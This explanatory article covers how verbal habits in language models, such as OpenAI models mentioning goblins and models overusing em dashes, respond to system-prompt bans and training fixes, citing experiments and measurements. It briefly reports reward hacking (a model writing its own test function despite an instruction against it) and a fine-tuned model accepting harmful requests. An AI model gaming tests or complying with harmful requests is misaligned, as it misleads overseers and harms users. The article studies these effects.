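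So a rewarded behaviour can spread without reuse of the model's answers, and here the instruction against it had no visible effect. But nobody tested whether a model of this size would classify writing its own test function as "reward hacking", so it is unclear whether the model understood the instruction.

### Removing the habit or suppressing it

OpenAI used four remedies, which act at different points.

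| Remedy | What it changes | Reported effect on goblins |
|---|---|---|
| Retire the Nerdy personality | The prompts users can choose, and what later models need to learn | A drop for GPT-5.4 Thinking |
| Remove the reward that favoured creatures | Later reinforcement learning | No separate figure |
| Filter creature words from training data | Later fine-tuning | No separate figure |
| Forbid creatures in the Codex prompt | The input to GPT-5.5 | No figure |

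Retiring Nerdy in mid-March could have sharply reduced goblin mentions without any retraining. If the affected users' answers then mentioned goblins as rarely as everyone else's, total mentions would have fallen by 1 − 33.3/97.5, or about 66%. The change removed the prompt that brought out the habit most, but GPT-5.4 still had the habit in its weights.

GPT-5.5 makes the distinction clearer. It launched without a Nerdy personality, yet OpenAI says it mentioned the creatures more than GPT-5.4 did, even with Nerdy answers left out. Its training had started before OpenAI found the cause. The headline of TidBITS's *ChatGPT’s Goblin Obsession Evades OpenAI’s Fixes* (2026) overstates the failure, because the changes to training came too late for GPT-5.5 and could still work in later models.

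Removing the source of a habit should be more reliable than an instruction, because it weakens the habit that the instruction would have to override. But developers must first know what the source is, as they must when adding counterexamples to correct a shortcut. Filtering can also remove legitimate uses, as it would have with the frogs.

Zhao and colleagues tested a method that doesn't require anyone to identify the unwanted habit. While a model trains under one prompt, they penalise it for changing its behaviour when there is no system prompt:

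loss = training loss under the chosen prompt + KL(original model, new model)

The penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are, to compare the models' answers without a system prompt. When the models were trained under the "helpful assistant" prompt, goblins appeared in 4.5% of Qwen's answers under other prompts with the penalty and 39.4% without it. For Llama, the figures were 6.1% and 50.5%. Neither model mentioned goblins less often under the training prompt. A version of the penalty for reinforcement learning cut reward hacking to 0.2% or less under all four prompts and kept most of the improvement in solving problems.

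This approach would suit a company that wanted goblins only in a Nerdy personality. It hasn't been shown to work on models of GPT-5.5's size.

### Did the Codex instruction work?

OpenAI's account doesn't give the rates of creature mentions with and without the instruction against them, so it doesn't show whether the instruction worked. Employees noticed GPT-5.5's fondness for goblins in Codex before the company added the instruction. The researcher Ethan Mollick, quoted in Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* (2026), inferred from the instruction that the model would otherwise mention goblins a lot. That inference is sensible, but it isn't evidence of how well the instruction suppressed the habit.

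*Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that Arena, a site where people compare models, said it had confirmed the rise in creature words from its traffic and had no instruction against them. The post also includes a small experiment with ten trials for each model and prompt. The table shows how many answers mentioned goblins without a system prompt and with Codex's system prompt.

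| Request | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name a creature that starts with G | 5 → 1 | 0 → 3 | 0 → 0 |
| Favourite word that starts with G and ends with N | 8 → 0 | 3 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| What to discuss about fantasy and adventure | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |

GPT-5.5 never mentioned goblins in these tests, so there was nothing for the instruction to suppress. The fall from 8 to 0 for GPT-5.2 is unlikely to be chance, but any part of the Codex prompt, which is over 3,500 words long, could have caused it. The prompt also changed GPT-5.5's answer on whether goblins are good or bad, from "bad" in all ten trials to "good" in all ten.

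The requests don't match the habit well either. The ban allows goblins where they are relevant, as they are to a question about creatures, and the prompt for that question told the models to ignore their system prompt. The post takes the low counts as evidence against reinforcement learning as the cause. However, OpenAI found the creatures mainly in metaphors, and a one-word answer is too short to contain one.

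A better test would change only the instruction, and it would be easy to run. OpenAI published a command that starts Codex after deleting every line of its prompt that contains "goblins". Researchers could give GPT-5.5 the same coding tasks with the full prompt and with the shortened one, and count the mentions of creatures that had nothing to do with the task.

Zhao and colleagues included the wording of OpenAI's ban among the prompts they used on their own models after goblin training, but they report only the average over all the prompts. They give separate figures for a different habit, accepting harmful requests. After fine-tuning, Qwen3-4B accepted 100% of these requests without a system prompt and 26.2% with an instruction to refuse them, so the instruction greatly reduced the trained behaviour but didn't remove it. Before fine-tuning, the model accepted none in either condition, so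 this comparison can't show how much the instruction would achieve without an opposing habit.

It is also hard to tell whether OpenAI's changes to training have worked since. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Verbal tics in frontier language models*, reviewed evidence up to 1 October 2026, including material on GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, and found few comparable measurements for the newest models from any developer. OpenAI's material on the writing of GPT-6 Sol and Luna gives goals and selected examples but no rate.

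Wu and colleagues recommend counting both how often a pattern occurs and how often it is out of place. For goblins, the second measure would be

unwarranted rate = responses with an out-of-place goblin / all responses

Taken alone, a drop in the model's use of the word "goblin" could mean that it had also stopped mentioning goblins to people who asked about them, or that it had started mentioning another creature instead.

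### Em dashes

Em dashes are better evidence of how an instruction can affect a verbal habit. Users had long complained that ChatGPT kept using them after they asked it to stop. On 14 November 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that ChatGPT would now comply if users put the request in their custom instructions, a setting that applies to all of their conversations. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT finally fixes the em dash habit because punctuation matters* (2025) warned that a request typed into a single chat might still fail. Altman's post didn't include measurements or explain what had changed.

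Freeburg (2026), in *The Last Fingerprint*, measured how a ban on em dashes affected the writing of four models. Each model wrote essays of about 1,000 words on ten everyday topics. The first version of the request had no restrictions, the second asked for no headings, bullet points or other markdown formatting, and the third added "Do not use em dashes." The table shows em dashes per 1,000 words and how far the rate fell from the first version to the third.

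| Model | No restrictions | No formatting | No formatting or em dashes | Total fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 11.51 | 8.20 | 3.86 | 66% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 8.66 | 4.75 | 1.57 | 82% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.46 | 0.19 | 0.00 | 100% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.00 | 100% |

Eight published essays by people averaged 3.23 em dashes per 1,000 words, slightly fewer than GPT-4.1 used when told not to use any. In 5,000-word essays, GPT-4.1 used 6.97 per 1,000 words with that instruction, down from 14.03 without it.

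Whether this counts as failure depends on the measure, because a model can follow an instruction at nearly every point where the habit might appear and still break it in almost every essay. The ban reduced GPT-4.1's em dashes by 66%, a large effect, but an essay follows the instruction only if it contains none. If the remaining dashes were scattered at random, about 2% of GPT-4.1's 1,000-word essays would have none (exp(−3.86)), compared with 21% of DeepSeek V3's.

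Without restrictions, Claude Opus 4.6 used em dashes about as often as DeepSeek V3, yet it stopped completely when instructed to. How often a habit appears therefore doesn't determine how well an instruction suppresses it. Freeburg attributes such differences to how each company trains its models after pretraining, which is plausible, but outsiders can't check it.

GPT-5.4 used few em dashes even without the ban. In Freeburg's larger comparison of twelve models, it used 1.43 per 1,000 words without restrictions, compared with 10.62 for GPT-4.1. OpenAI seems to have removed the habit, or at least weakened it, in training. Freeburg also compared two versions of Llama 3.1 8B, and found four em dashes in about 8,000 words from the base version and none in about 9,000 from the instruction-tuned one. That is too few to show much about what training removed. The older GPT-4.1 is better evidence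 of a habit that persisted despite a plain instruction, although the tests didn't ask it to identify an em dash or to edit one out of a sentence.
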